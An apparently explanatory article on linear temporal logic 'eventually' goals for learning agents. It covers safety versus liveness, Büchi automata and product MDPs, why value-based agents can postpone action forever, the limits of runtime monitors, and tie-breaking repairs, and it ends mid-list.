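# "Eventually" goals for agents: liveness specifications and endless postponement

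## Temporal-logic goals and the agents that pursue them

An "eventually" goal, such as "deliver the box", requires an agent to bring about some result but sets no deadline. Computer scientists write such goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing behaviour over time that Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs. More recently, researchers have used LTL to tell learning agents what to do. Because an agent can meet an "eventually" goal however late it acts, no single postponement violates the goal, but an agent that postpones at every step never meets it.

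Researchers turned to logic because they were dissatisfied with the usual way of instructing a learning agent, a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse robot that has to move boxes without hitting anything. The designer must decide when to give rewards, how heavily to penalize a collision relative to the reward for a delivery, and how often to give feedback along the way. Each of these choices changes what the robot learns. In logic, the task can be written as F g ∧ G ¬o, which means that the robot must eventually reach the target g, however long that takes, and always stay off the obstacles o.

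### Traces and temporal operators

A run of an agent in its environment produces a trace, an infinite sequence that lists which basic facts hold at each step, such as whether a box is at its target. If the process halts, the usual convention is to repeat its last state forever so that the trace stays infinite.

LTL formulas combine basic facts using "not", "and", "or" and a few operators about time. Two of these operators, X and U, are enough to define the rest. X φ ("next") holds at a step when φ holds at the following step. ψ U φ ("until") holds at a step when φ holds at that step or a later one, and ψ holds at every step before then, starting from the current one. F φ ("eventually") is shorthand for "true U φ", so it requires only that φ hold now or at some later step. G φ ("always") is shorthand for ¬F¬φ, so it requires that φ hold now and at every later step. A trace satisfies a formula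 when the formula holds at its first step.

The definition of U requires φ to hold after some finite number of steps but doesn't limit that number. Much of the awkwardness of "eventually" comes from the lack of a limit.

The letter X unfortunately has two jobs in this literature. In front of a formula, as in X done, it is the operator "next". Standing alone after F or G, it is a placeholder for whatever event the goal is about. With the second use in mind, four patterns cover nearly all the goals that matter here:

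- F X: X happens at least once, at any time. This is a reachability goal.
- GF X: X happens infinitely often, since at every step there is an occurrence of X now or still to come. This is a Büchi goal, after the mathematician Julius Richard Büchi.
- FG X: from some step on, X holds without interruption.
- G(request → F grant): every request receives a grant, at the same step or later.

The order of the operators matters. A lamp that blinks forever satisfies GF on but not FG on.

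F done holds at a step exactly when done holds there or F done holds at the next step (F done ≡ done ∨ X F done). This equivalence is true but does not define F, because it would still hold if we took F done to be true at every step of a trace on which done never occurs. The definition through U rules this out by requiring done to occur after a finite number of steps.

### Safety and liveness

Computer science had names for the difference between F X and G X before anyone wrote goals for learning agents this way. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties to be proved of a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. His examples were partial correctness (the program never stops with a wrong answer) and termination (it does stop). Lamport later recalled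 that he was generalising from Robert Floyd's work, in which Floyd had proved both things about ordinary sequential programs. Few programs with several processes are supposed to terminate, so Lamport needed a broader notion of something that must eventually happen.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives an exact definition of liveness. It treats a property as the set P of traces that have it.

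- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some infinite continuation that puts the whole trace in P.

A violation of a safety property therefore first occurs at an identifiable step. Once the robot hits an obstacle, nothing it does afterwards can make the trace satisfy the property. With a liveness property, in Alpern and Schneider's phrase, "no partial execution is irremediable". They also point out that the good thing a liveness property prescribes need not happen at any particular step. Their example is starvation freedom, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often. That good thing is an infinite collection of events, so an observer could not declare it achieved at any step.

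All four patterns above are liveness properties, provided the wanted event can happen at all, because any finite beginning can be extended to a trace that satisfies the goal. If X holds at every step after that beginning, the trace satisfies F X, GF X and FG X. If a grant occurs at every later step, the trace satisfies the fourth pattern. None of the four is a safety property, because, as Alpern and Schneider observe, the only property in both classes is the trivial one that every trace has. For example, a trace on which X never happens violates F X, but after any finite beginning of that trace, X could still happen. G X is a safety property, since the first step without X violates it whatever happens later.

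Many goals combine safety and liveness. "E1 until E2" is the conjunction of a safety property (no step without E1 comes before the first E2) and a liveness property (E2 eventually happens), and is itself neither. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property splits this way. Given any property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L consist of P together with every trace outside S. The traces in both S and L are then exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because any finite beginning either has a continuation in P or has none, in which case all its continuations lie outside S and so inside L. The warehouse robot's formula is already split into these two parts, and a robot that never moves off a clear patch of floor satisfies the safety part, G ¬o.

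Absolute liveness, a narrower class than liveness, captures more exactly how little the past matters to an "eventually" goal. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) builds its learning method around this notion, which Alpern and Schneider credit to A. P. Sistla. A property is absolutely live if at least one trace satisfies it and putting any finite sequence in front of a satisfying trace gives another satisfying trace. F X, GF X and FG X all qualify. The request-and-grant goal does not, because a trace with no requests and no grants satisfies it but no longer does once a single request is placed in front. For the goals that qualify, an idle opening of any finite length does not affect whether the trace counts as a success.

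If X happens only at the first step, the trace satisfies F X, but deleting that step leaves a trace that does not. Deleting any finite beginning from a trace that satisfies GF X leaves one that still satisfies it. An agent pursuing F X is therefore finished once X happens, while an agent pursuing GF X must always bring X about again.

### Agents, policies and the probability of success

Temporal logic classifies traces, which an agent produces by choosing actions whose results usually depend partly on chance. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each, and, for every state s and available action a, a probability T(s, a)(s′) that the next state is s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each state is labeled with the basic facts that hold there, so a run through the states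 yields a trace.

A policy gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, after every history. It is memoryless if the choice depends only on the current state. Once the policy and the starting state are fixed, the MDP becomes a purely random process that generates traces. The policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that this process generates a trace that meets the goal. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher satisfaction probability.

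In a small example from Jothimurugan and colleagues, an agent in state s0 has two actions. The first leads to the target s1 or to a dead end s3, with equal probability. The second leads to an intermediate state s2, where every action moves the agent to s1 with a small probability ε > 0 and otherwise leaves it in s2. For the goal "eventually s1", the first action succeeds with probability 0.5. The second succeeds with probability 1 however small ε is, even though the expected wait grows as ε shrinks.

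If ε is one in a million, the average stay in s2 is a million steps, and the satisfaction probability is still exactly 1. One trace stays in s2 forever, but the chance of still being there after n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so that trace has probability zero and does not lower the satisfaction probability.

### From a formula to a product

Many LTL goals require memory. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to go from s to t and then return to s. Along the way, the right direction depends on whether the agent has already been to t, which can't be determined from its position. A policy or reward function that depends only on position therefore can't handle both legs. The solution is to run a very small state machine alongside the environment to track progress.

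A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many internal states that reads a trace one label at a time, moving between its states as it reads. Some of its transitions count as accepting, and it accepts a trace if some way of reading it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The properties that Büchi automata can recognise are called omega-regular. They include every property expressible in LTL and some that are not.

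An automaton is deterministic if each label leaves it only one possible move, so it has no choices to make. Deterministic automata would be preferable, but deterministic Büchi automata cannot recognise every omega-regular property, and FG X is one they cannot recognise. If one could, it would eventually take an accepting transition when given X at every step, because an endless run of X satisfies the goal. If it were then given a single step without X, followed by X at every step, it would eventually take another accepting transition for the same reason. Repeating this forever would produce a trace with infinitely many accepting transitions, so the automaton would accept it, even though X fails infinitely often and the trace therefore violates FG X.

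A nondeterministic automaton with two states can recognize FG X. It can loop in the first state on any label. At some point it jumps to the second, where every transition is accepting but it can continue only as long as X holds. The jump is a guess that X will hold from then on. Given the whole infinite trace, one can check whether a right moment for the jump exists, but an agent in an MDP must decide at each step whether to jump, knowing only the past.

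*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example of this problem. Its automaton must guess at every step whether the next letter will be a or b. It accepts every trace over those two letters, because some series of guesses is correct for any given trace. If a fair coin produces the letters, the trace has the property with probability 1, but the probability of guessing correctly forever is 0. An automaton is "good for MDPs", and so avoids this defect, if for every MDP the best achievable probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often equals the true optimal satisfaction probability.

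The usual choice is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which allows guesses only where they do little harm. Its initial part may contain guesses but no accepting transitions, while its final part is deterministic, contains all the accepting transitions and has no exit. The two-state automaton for FG X already has this shape. It works in an MDP because the agent can delay the jump to the final part until it reaches a region where it can keep X true forever. Recognising such a region requires knowledge of the environment but no foresight.

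Being limit-deterministic does not quite guarantee that an automaton is suitable. It could make one blind guess about the next coin toss, be deterministic from then on, and still be wrong half the time. The standard constructions avoid such guesses and yield a suitable limit-deterministic automaton for every omega-regular property. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) also prefer these automata to an older deterministic type because the Büchi condition specifies only transitions to seek and none to avoid, which matters when turning the goal into rewards.

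The product MDP runs the chosen automaton alongside the environment. Each of its states is a pair (s, q), where s is the state of the environment and q is the state of the automaton. When the agent takes action a in (s, q), the environment and the automaton each make a transition.

1. The automaton reads the label of s, the state that the agent is leaving, and moves to a state q′ that its transitions allow. If they allow several, the choice among them becomes part of the agent's action.
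2. The environment moves to s′ with the same probability as before, T(s, a)(s′).

A transition of the product is accepting exactly when the automaton's part of it is accepting.

On the product, every omega-regular goal becomes a Büchi goal, which is to take accepting transitions infinitely often. Kazemi and colleagues note that the product always has optimal policies that are memoryless and deterministic. In the original environment, such a policy needs only finite memory, to keep track of the automaton's state.

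How quickly accepting transitions recur does not matter. In their 2018 paper, Hahn and colleagues rank a policy that is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps above one that has a 0.5 probability of taking them at every step and a 0.5 probability of never taking any.

Whether a run satisfies the goal depends on where it settles. An end component is a set of states and actions in which the agent can reach every state from every other and no action can lead outside the set. Once inside an end component, the agent has a policy that stays there and, with probability 1, takes every action in it infinitely often. Under any policy, a run settles into some end component with probability 1. The best achievable satisfaction probability is therefore the best achievable probability of reaching an end component that contains an accepting transition.

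An agent that reaches an end component with an accepting transition may still fail to achieve its goal. The component may contain smaller end components that have no accepting transitions, and the agent can cycle in one of those forever.

### The button machine

The smallest environment in which an "eventually" goal can go wrong has two states. In W (for "waiting"), the agent can choose "wait", which leaves it in W, or "press", which moves it to D. In D, the fact "done" holds, and the only action, "stay", keeps the agent there. Every transition has probability 1. The agent starts in W, and the goal is F done.

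The automaton for F done has two states, q0 ("done" not yet seen) and q1 ("done" seen). A label containing "done" moves it from q0 to q1, and any other label keeps it in q0. Once in q1, it stays there whatever the label, and this loop is the only accepting transition. The automaton is deterministic, so the current state and label always determine the next state.

The product starts in (W, q0), and working through the actions one at a time gives the whole of it:

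| State | Action | Label of the state left | Next state | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (W, q0) | wait | not done | (W, q0) | no |
| (W, q0) | press | not done | (D, q0) | no |
| (D, q0) | stay | done | (D, q1) | no |
| (D, q1) | stay | done | (D, q1) | yes |

The fourth pair, (W, q1), never occurs because the agent cannot return to W after "done" has held. The state (D, q0) exists because the automaton reads the label of the state the agent is leaving, so it registers "done" one step after the press.

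There are two end components. One consists of (D, q1) with the action "stay" and contains the accepting loop. The other consists of (W, q0) with the action "wait". It contains no accepting transition, but it is still an end component because the agent can stay in it forever and no chance event will force it out.

In this machine, a policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that it ever presses. The only two deterministic memoryless policies are "always wait", which has probability 0, and "press at once", which has probability 1. Memory adds the policy "wait until step n, then press" for every number n, and each of these has probability 1. The memoryless policy that tosses a coin at every step and presses on heads also has probability 1, since the chance of endless tails is zero.

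Pressing at step 1 and pressing at step one million satisfy F done equally. Never pressing fails it.

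## Why an "eventually" goal never requires action now

Suppose the agent in the button machine has waited for a hundred steps and has to choose again. It could press. But if it waits once more, it can press at the step after, and the trace will satisfy F done just as well. The same reasoning applied at step 1 and will apply at step one million. Written out, it has three premises:

1. While the goal is unmet, some continuation of the trace still meets it.
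2. Waiting one more step leaves such a continuation open.
3. The goal requires an act now only if success is possible with that act and impossible without it.

It follows that F done never requires the agent to press now. Yet an agent that waits at every step never achieves F done.

### When the opportunity can close

The premise that success is still possible is stronger than liveness. Liveness guarantees a successful continuation, but that continuation may be any infinite sequence of states, and an agent can produce only the sequences its environment permits. "Eventually reach g" is a liveness property even for a robot locked in a room that does not contain g. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a small environment in which the target can become unreachable. One action leads to the target h with some probability, and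 the other leads with the same probability to a dead end q, where the agent can no longer satisfy F h.

The goal F h requires nothing of an agent in a dead end, since no act would help. If it ever requires a particular act, it does so earlier, while the agent still has a chance of reaching h and could lose it. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether waiting is harmless.

Waiting can cause failure if the button stops working after ten steps. An agent that has waited nine times must press it at step 10, because a tenth wait would rule out success.

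Now suppose the button breaks at random, with probability p at each wait. The second premise is still literally true, because the button might be working after any number of waits. But after n waits, the agent's highest achievable probability of satisfying the goal, judged from the start, has fallen to (1 − p)ⁿ. For an agent that maximizes this probability, the premises need rewording. Waiting is harmless if it leaves the highest achievable probability unchanged, and the goal requires an act if every alternative lowers it. Pressing at once is then the only optimal choice, even if the risk is one in a million per step.

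This limits the argument, since most real opportunities can close, but how much it helps in practice is less clear. If the risk is one in a million, a single wait reduces the agent's chance of success by only a millionth of its value, and a small error in the agent's estimates could hide that reduction.

In some environments, waiting never hurts the agent's chance of success. An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other. Kazemi and colleagues point out that in such an MDP, the best achievable probability of satisfying an absolutely live goal, such as F X or GF X, is zero or one. If the agent can succeed from one state, it can travel there from any other, and the time spent travelling does not count against it. So no action, including waiting, can lower that probability. Researchers often assume a communicating environment for agents that learn over a single lifetime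 without resets, because such agents need to be able to recover from early mistakes. Under this assumption, these goals never make any particular action urgent.

### Judging policies instead of acts

Someone who judges whole policies will reject the third premise. On this view, F done applies to the agent's whole policy rather than to single acts. The formal definitions in Yang and colleagues support this view, since they assign a value to a whole policy. By that measure, "always wait" is worse than "press at once" even before the agent has done anything. The goal therefore requires the agent, from the first step on, to have a policy under which it eventually presses. Similarly, a person who never answers a letter has failed to answer it, even if the answer wasn't due on any particular day.

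This reply is correct about what the goal demands, and it is enough for an agent that picks a policy once and carries it out. Such an agent might pick "wait until step 40, then press", and it would succeed. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of liveness properties depend on well-foundedness arguments, which typically identify a quantity that decreases during the run and cannot decrease forever. Here, that quantity is the number of steps left before the press.

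The reply does not settle what to do at a given step. Suppose the goal requires an act now if every optimal policy that fits the history so far takes it now. At step 40, "wait until step 40, then press" calls for a press. But "wait until step 41, then press" is also optimal and fits the same history, so the goal doesn't require a press at step 40. Because the goal sets no last step for pressing, waiting never reduces the permitted steps to one, whereas an agent that had to press at step 1, 2 or 3 would have only one option left after two waits.

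An agent that reconsiders its plan at every step can also fail even though every plan it adopts is optimal. At step 40, it replaces its plan with "wait until step 80, then press", and at step 80 it replaces that plan with another. Each plan, if followed, has satisfaction probability 1. The defender of policies can answer that the agent's real policy includes these revisions and so amounts to "always wait", which has satisfaction probability 0.

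That answer seems right, but it explains what is wrong with the habit of revising, not with any one revision. The agent would have pressed at step 40 without the revision there, so that revision prevented success at that step. Like every other revision, though, it left later success possible. The number of steps left before the press also can no longer be used to prove that the agent will succeed, because each revision raises that number again.

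A designer should therefore compare agents by judging their policies, which rules out the agent that always waits. An agent that decides one act at a time needs something more, such as a commitment to an earlier plan or a rule for choosing between equally good acts.

### From each wait to every wait

For every step n, some successful trace waits at all steps up to n, but no successful trace waits at every step. For many other goals, if there are successful traces that wait up to any given step, then there is also one that waits forever. The mathematics of limits explains why that inference fails here.

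Let tₙ be the trace on which "done" first holds at step n and holds from then on, and let t∞ be the trace on which it never holds. Let the distance between two traces be 2⁻ᵏ if they agree on exactly the first k steps, so traces that agree for longer are closer. Then tₙ and t∞ agree on exactly the first n − 1 steps, and the distance between them, 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, shrinks to zero as n grows. The traces t₁, t₂, t₃, … therefore converge to t∞, which does not satisfy F done, even though each of them does.

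Alpern and Schneider describe the same structure in topological terms. Each of their basic open sets consists of all the traces that share some finite beginning. The set of traces that satisfy F done is open, because once "done" occurs in a trace, every trace with the same beginning up to that point also satisfies the goal. The set is not closed, because t∞ is a limit of traces in the set but is not in the set itself. The safety properties are exactly the closed sets, and the liveness properties are exactly the dense sets, which means that every trace has satisfying traces arbitrarily close to it.

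According to Sistla (1994), in *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic*, a property is a safety property if a trace has it whenever every finite beginning of that trace can be extended to some trace that has it. This condition permits an argument from "each" to "all". If a robot's only goal is to avoid obstacles, and avoiding them forever is still possible after each step, then the robot has avoided them throughout. An agent with the goal F done cannot use this argument, because success remains possible after every finite beginning of every trace, and the argument would wrongly count every trace as a success, including t∞.

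The jump also appears among policies. As n grows, the policy "wait until step n, then press" agrees with "always wait" on longer and longer histories, but its probability of satisfying the goal stays at 1, while that of "always wait" is 0.

Büchi goals (GF X) and goals of the form FG X are neither open nor closed. They are one level above open and closed goals in a classification that Manna's *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* matches to the lower levels of the Borel hierarchy, which builds more complicated sets out of open and closed ones. A trace satisfies GF X if, for every n, X occurs after step n. Each of these conditions is open, but the trace must meet infinitely many of them. To satisfy FG X, a trace needs to meet the closed condition "X holds at every step after n" for only one n.

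An agent pursuing FG X can postpone its last lapse forever. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues give an example in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, with the goal FG a and two states, only one of which is labelled a. The agent sees a for one step, then two, then three, and so on, with an interruption after each stretch. If each interruption lasts one step, then after a hundred stretches the agent has spent about 2% of its time away from a, and this share keeps falling towards zero. The agent earns the same average reward as one that stays in the a state forever, but it never satisfies FG a. No single lapse causes the failure, because the agent could have stayed in the a state forever after any of them.

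The argument for endless postponement is easy to overstate, because these claims about the button machine are different and all true:

- At no step does F done require the agent to press.
- There is a policy that satisfies F done with probability 1.
- An agent that chooses act by act, and rejects only those acts that would make success impossible, may never press.

The last claim uses "may" because such an agent is free to press at any step. Whether it ever does depends on how it chooses between acts it has no reason to reject, so two agents that reject no acts can have different chances of success. An agent that presses with the same positive probability at each step succeeds with probability 1. If an agent's probability of pressing is instead 1/4 at step 1, 1/9 at step 2, 1/16 at step 3 and so on, the probability that it never presses is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which equals 1/2.

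### Absolute liveness as indifference to delay

If a goal is a liveness property, it can still be met after any delay, but Alpern and Schneider point out that the continuation that meets it may depend on what has already happened. If the goal is absolutely live, a continuation that works after one history works after any other, so an agent with a working plan can idle for a while and then carry out the same plan, provided the environment still permits it.

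Kazemi and colleagues give an example of a liveness property that delay can affect: a ∨ F b, which requires a at the first step or b at some time. It is a liveness property because b can always still happen. But if a trace succeeds only because a holds at the first step, adding a step without a or b in front of it makes it fail. After such a delay, the agent can succeed only through b.

A formula φ that at least one trace satisfies is absolutely live exactly when φ is equivalent to F φ. Every formula φ implies F φ, since "eventually" includes now. When φ is absolutely live, F φ also implies φ. Delay is then irrelevant, because a trace that satisfies φ when counted from some later step also satisfies it when counted from the start.

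F X and GF X pass this test because putting another F in front doesn't change what they require. G(request → F grant) fails because the extra F weakens the goal to "from some step on, every request receives a grant", which allows unanswered requests before that step.

Request-and-grant is not absolutely live, but this does not make granting urgent. Once a request has arrived, the remaining goal is F grant, which is absolutely live, so the agent can postpone the grant just as it can postpone pressing the button.

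Putting F in front of any satisfiable goal makes it absolutely live, and Kazemi and colleagues propose doing this to apply their learning method more widely. This changes some goals drastically. The warehouse robot's formula becomes F(F g ∧ G ¬o), and a robot satisfies it even if it hits obstacles every day for ten years, as long as it then stops hitting them for good and reaches its target.

Sistla uses the name "fairness property" only for properties where adding or deleting a finite beginning never changes whether a trace satisfies them. GF X is one, so what happens in any finite stretch, such as the first million steps, doesn't affect whether a trace satisfies it.

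### What a finite record can establish

An overseer who watches an agent only ever has a finite record of what it has done. Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks running systems against formulas on the basis of such records. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give LTL a semantics with three truth values for this purpose. After a finite record u, the value of a formula is:

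- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies the formula;
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies it;
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

Any LTL formula can be converted into a monitor, a finite-state machine that reads the record step by step and outputs the formula's current value. It reports "true" or "false" as soon as the record justifies that verdict.

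For F done, the monitor outputs "inconclusive" until "done" occurs and "true" from then on. It never outputs "false". Yang and colleagues observe that it can take the entire infinite trace to establish that the trace violates an "eventually" goal. They also prove that if no fixed number of steps can decide a goal, there are strict limits on what a learning agent can guarantee.

For GF X the monitor is even less informative. Any finite record can be continued with X at every step or with no X at all, so the value is always "inconclusive". Bauer and colleagues call a record "ugly" if no finite continuation of it could ever lead to a verdict, and they call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly records. For GF X even the empty record is ugly, so the overseer might as well stop before the agent starts. The same definitions give the following results for the goals discussed so far:

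| Goal | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| G X | no | yes, with one step without X |
| F X | yes, with one occurrence of X | no |
| GF X | no | no |
| FG X | no | no |
| G(request → F grant) | no | no |
| F g ∧ G ¬o | no | yes, with one collision |

The last row matters most for oversight. A monitor for the warehouse robot can detect a collision but can never detect a failure to deliver. If the robot stands still on a clear patch of floor, the monitor outputs "inconclusive" for as long as it runs. If the delivery had a deadline, the monitor could detect a failure as soon as the deadline passed.

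The problem also affects ordinary software. Bauer and colleagues describe a monitor for C++ programs that checks ¬spawn U init, which means no thread may start before the program has finished initialising. The monitor reports a violation if a thread starts too early and success if initialisation finishes first. But the "until" operator (U) also requires initialisation to finish eventually, so a program that hangs before either event violates the formula, and the monitor never reports the violation.

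A monitorable goal can therefore be violated without the monitor ever reporting it. F X is monitorable because any finite record can still be extended to one that confirms it, but if X never happens, the monitor outputs "inconclusive" forever. Even knowing that the output will always be "inconclusive" would not always settle whether the goal is satisfied. For G X, it would mean that the trace satisfies the goal, while for F X it would mean that the trace violates it. Bauer and colleagues construct a monitorable formula, ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p, for which it could mean either. A trace with only p at every step satisfies this formula and a trace with only q at every step violates it, but the monitor outputs "inconclusive" forever on both.

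These limits apply to an overseer who has only the record. Bauer and colleagues contrast runtime verification, which checks the observed execution, with model checking, which examines all possible executions of a system. Someone who can inspect both the button machine and the agent's policy can establish, without running them, that "always wait" loops in W forever and so violates F done. But model checking needs a precise description of the system, and runtime verification is useful partly because it also works when no such description exists.

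## Why success probabilities cannot tell acting from waiting

The obvious way for an agent to decide one act at a time is to estimate how likely it is to reach its goal after each available act, then take an act with the highest probability. In the button machine, waiting and pressing have exactly the same probability, and an agent that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting never presses.

### The Bellman equations

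Let V(s) be the highest achievable probability of reaching the target from state s. Let Q(s, a) be the highest achievable probability if the agent takes action a now and acts as well as possible from then on. These quantities satisfy the Bellman equations, which carry the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

- V(s) = 1 if s is a target, and V(s) = 0 if s is a dead end.
- In every other state, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) among the available actions.
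- Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a)(s′) · V(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

The equations are undiscounted, so they put no penalty on delay.

In the button machine, D is the target, so V(D) = 1. Pressing leads to D, which makes Q(W, press) = 1. Waiting leads back to W, so Q(W, wait) = V(W), and V(W) is also 1 because the agent can still press.

Both numbers are correct, since an agent that has waited once can still succeed with certainty. But Q(W, wait) is the success probability of an agent that waits once and then acts well. An agent that picks "wait" because of this number faces the same two numbers at the next step. If it breaks the tie the same way every time, it waits forever and its success probability is 0.

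Büchi goals have the same problem. Hahn and colleagues (2018) describe a product with one state and two actions, an accepting loop and a non-accepting loop. Both actions have value 1, because after any number of non-accepting loops the agent can still switch to the accepting one forever.

### A button that can fail

Now suppose that pressing works with probability 0.8 and otherwise breaks the button for good. The agent gets only one press, so the true value of W is 0.8. The Bellman equation for W becomes

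V(W) = max{V(W), 0.8},

and every number from 0.8 to 1 solves it. Take V(W) = 0.95. Waiting then has value 0.95 because it leads to W, and W has value 0.95 because the agent can wait there. The equivalence F done ≡ done ∨ X F done left the same gap. The correct value is the least solution, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes.

Value iteration, the standard way to solve these equations, starts from a guess for V and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side. The result depends on the guess:

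| Round | Wait, from V(W) = 0 | Press | New V(W) | Wait, from V(W) = 1 | Press | New V(W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

An agent that starts with its estimate of success at 1 waits forever, and the estimate stays at 1. Starting at 0 gives the right value, but pressing scores higher than waiting only in round 1 of the calculation. From round 2 on, the two actions are tied.

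This happens because the two calculations compute different probabilities. After n rounds starting from 0, V(s) is the best probability of reaching the target within n steps, and with one step left, the agent can reach it only by pressing. After n rounds starting from 1, V(s) is the best probability of staying out of dead ends for n steps, which is a safety goal that waiting fully satisfies.

A learner that doesn't know the probabilities has to estimate these values from experience. Q-learning, the best-known method, keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for each state-action pair. After each step, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the highest estimate in the next state. Waiting leaves the agent in W, so the estimate for waiting moves towards the larger of Q(W, wait) and Q(W, press). The larger of the two is never below Q(W, wait), so the estimate for waiting can rise but never fall.

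This makes starting at 0 less safe than the table suggests. Suppose the learner's estimate for "press" is the success rate so far. If the first press works, that estimate is 1. If the learner then waits for the first time, a common choice of step size makes it copy the best available estimate, so Q(W, wait) also becomes 1. After a thousand more presses, the estimate for pressing has settled near 0.8, but the estimate for waiting is still 1.

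In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) warn that undiscounted Q-learning can get stuck at a wrong solution in this way. They point out that if every estimate starts at 1, Q-learning cannot lower any of them.

### The same fault in any end component

W with the action "wait" is the simplest end component. In a larger one, the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, so all the states have the same highest achievable probability of success. Every action that stays inside preserves this probability, so moving towards the exit and moving in circles have the same value in the Bellman equations.

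*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) gives an example with two states, p and q, whose values depend on each other. When value iteration starts from 1, both states therefore keep the value 1. The error can also spread to states outside the pair. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), the agent may fall into a pair of states that lead only to each other. The starting state's true value is 0.5, but value iteration from 1 leaves it at 1.

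### Preserving value and realising it

Probability theorists studied this problem long before anyone trained agents on temporal logic. According to *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008), Dubins and Savage (1965) characterised optimal behaviour by "thriftiness" and "equalization". Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, adapt both conditions to reaching a target before a forbidden region. A thrifty policy never takes an action that lowers the highest achievable probability of success. An equalizing policy eventually turns the probability it has preserved into actual success.

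The two conditions fit into one piece of bookkeeping. Call the value of runs that have reached neither the target nor a dead end "pending". Then a policy's success probability equals the value of the starting state, minus the value its actions throw away, minus the value that stays pending forever. Suppose the 0.8 machine also has a worse button, which works with probability 0.5 and leaves no second chance:

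| Policy | Starting value | Thrown away | Pending forever | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the good button at once | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Press the worse button at once | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always wait | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Press the good button with probability 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16, … | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A policy is optimal exactly when both middle columns are zero. Comparing the values of actions detects only the losses in the "thrown away" column. The agent described earlier that keeps revising its plan passes this comparison at every revision but still fails, because its value stays pending.

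The same distinction appears in game theory. *Submixing and Shift-invariant Stochastic Games* (2014) calls a strategy "locally optimal" if it plays only value-preserving actions. Every optimal strategy is locally optimal, but a locally optimal strategy need not be optimal.

Thriftiness is enough in problems where nothing can stay pending forever. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that an optimal memoryless policy exists, assuming that every policy they consider reaches the target or the forbidden region in finite time. Discounting has a similar effect because it shrinks any pending value towards zero.

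A good policy still exists. As noted earlier, a Büchi goal on the product always has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic, and the same is true for reachability in any finite MDP. In the 0.8 machine, that policy is to press at once. The problem comes from using the values of single actions to select a policy.

### Four repairs

Hahn and colleagues break ties by choosing uniformly at random among all actions with the highest value. In the button machine, the agent is then still waiting after n steps with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is below one in a thousand after ten steps. The method works in any finite MDP if the values are exact. From every state with positive value, some sequence of highest-value actions can lead to the target, and an agent that chooses randomly among them has at least some fixed chance of following such a sequence in each stretch of steps. The probability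 that it keeps missing these chances forever is zero.

Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss (2024), in *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive*, use random choice for the same purpose in ordinary software. Their example is a railway crossing where at least three freight trains must eventually approach and passenger trains may approach at any time. A program can obey every safety rule and still let passenger trains through forever. Fixed schedules prevent this but rule out many acceptable orders of trains. Yaacov and colleagues instead have the program choose uniformly at random among all events that keep success possible, and they prove that the run meets its liveness requirements with probability 1.

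Random choice can be very slow, though. In a 20-cell corridor, an agent can move forward or return to the start at each step. Both actions have value 1, so the agent picks between them with equal probability and gets through only after choosing "forward" 20 times in a row. That takes about 2.1 million steps on average, while an agent that always goes forward needs 20.

Mixing can also fail when the estimates are wrong about which actions tie. If the estimate for waiting is stuck at 1 while the estimate for pressing is 0.8, the mixture contains only waiting. A false tie can also lower the chance of success. In one of Hahn and colleagues' test models, the agent chooses once between a path that succeeds and a path that fails. For some settings of their method, the learner rated the two paths equally, and the mixture succeeded with probability 0.5 instead of 1.

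**Reducing the distance to the goal.** An agent can avoid the coin by keeping only the best actions and then, among those, choosing one that brings it closer:

1. Give every target distance 0.
2. Give distance 1 to each remaining state in which some best action can lead directly to a target, and fix that action.
3. Continue outwards in the same way until no more states can be added.

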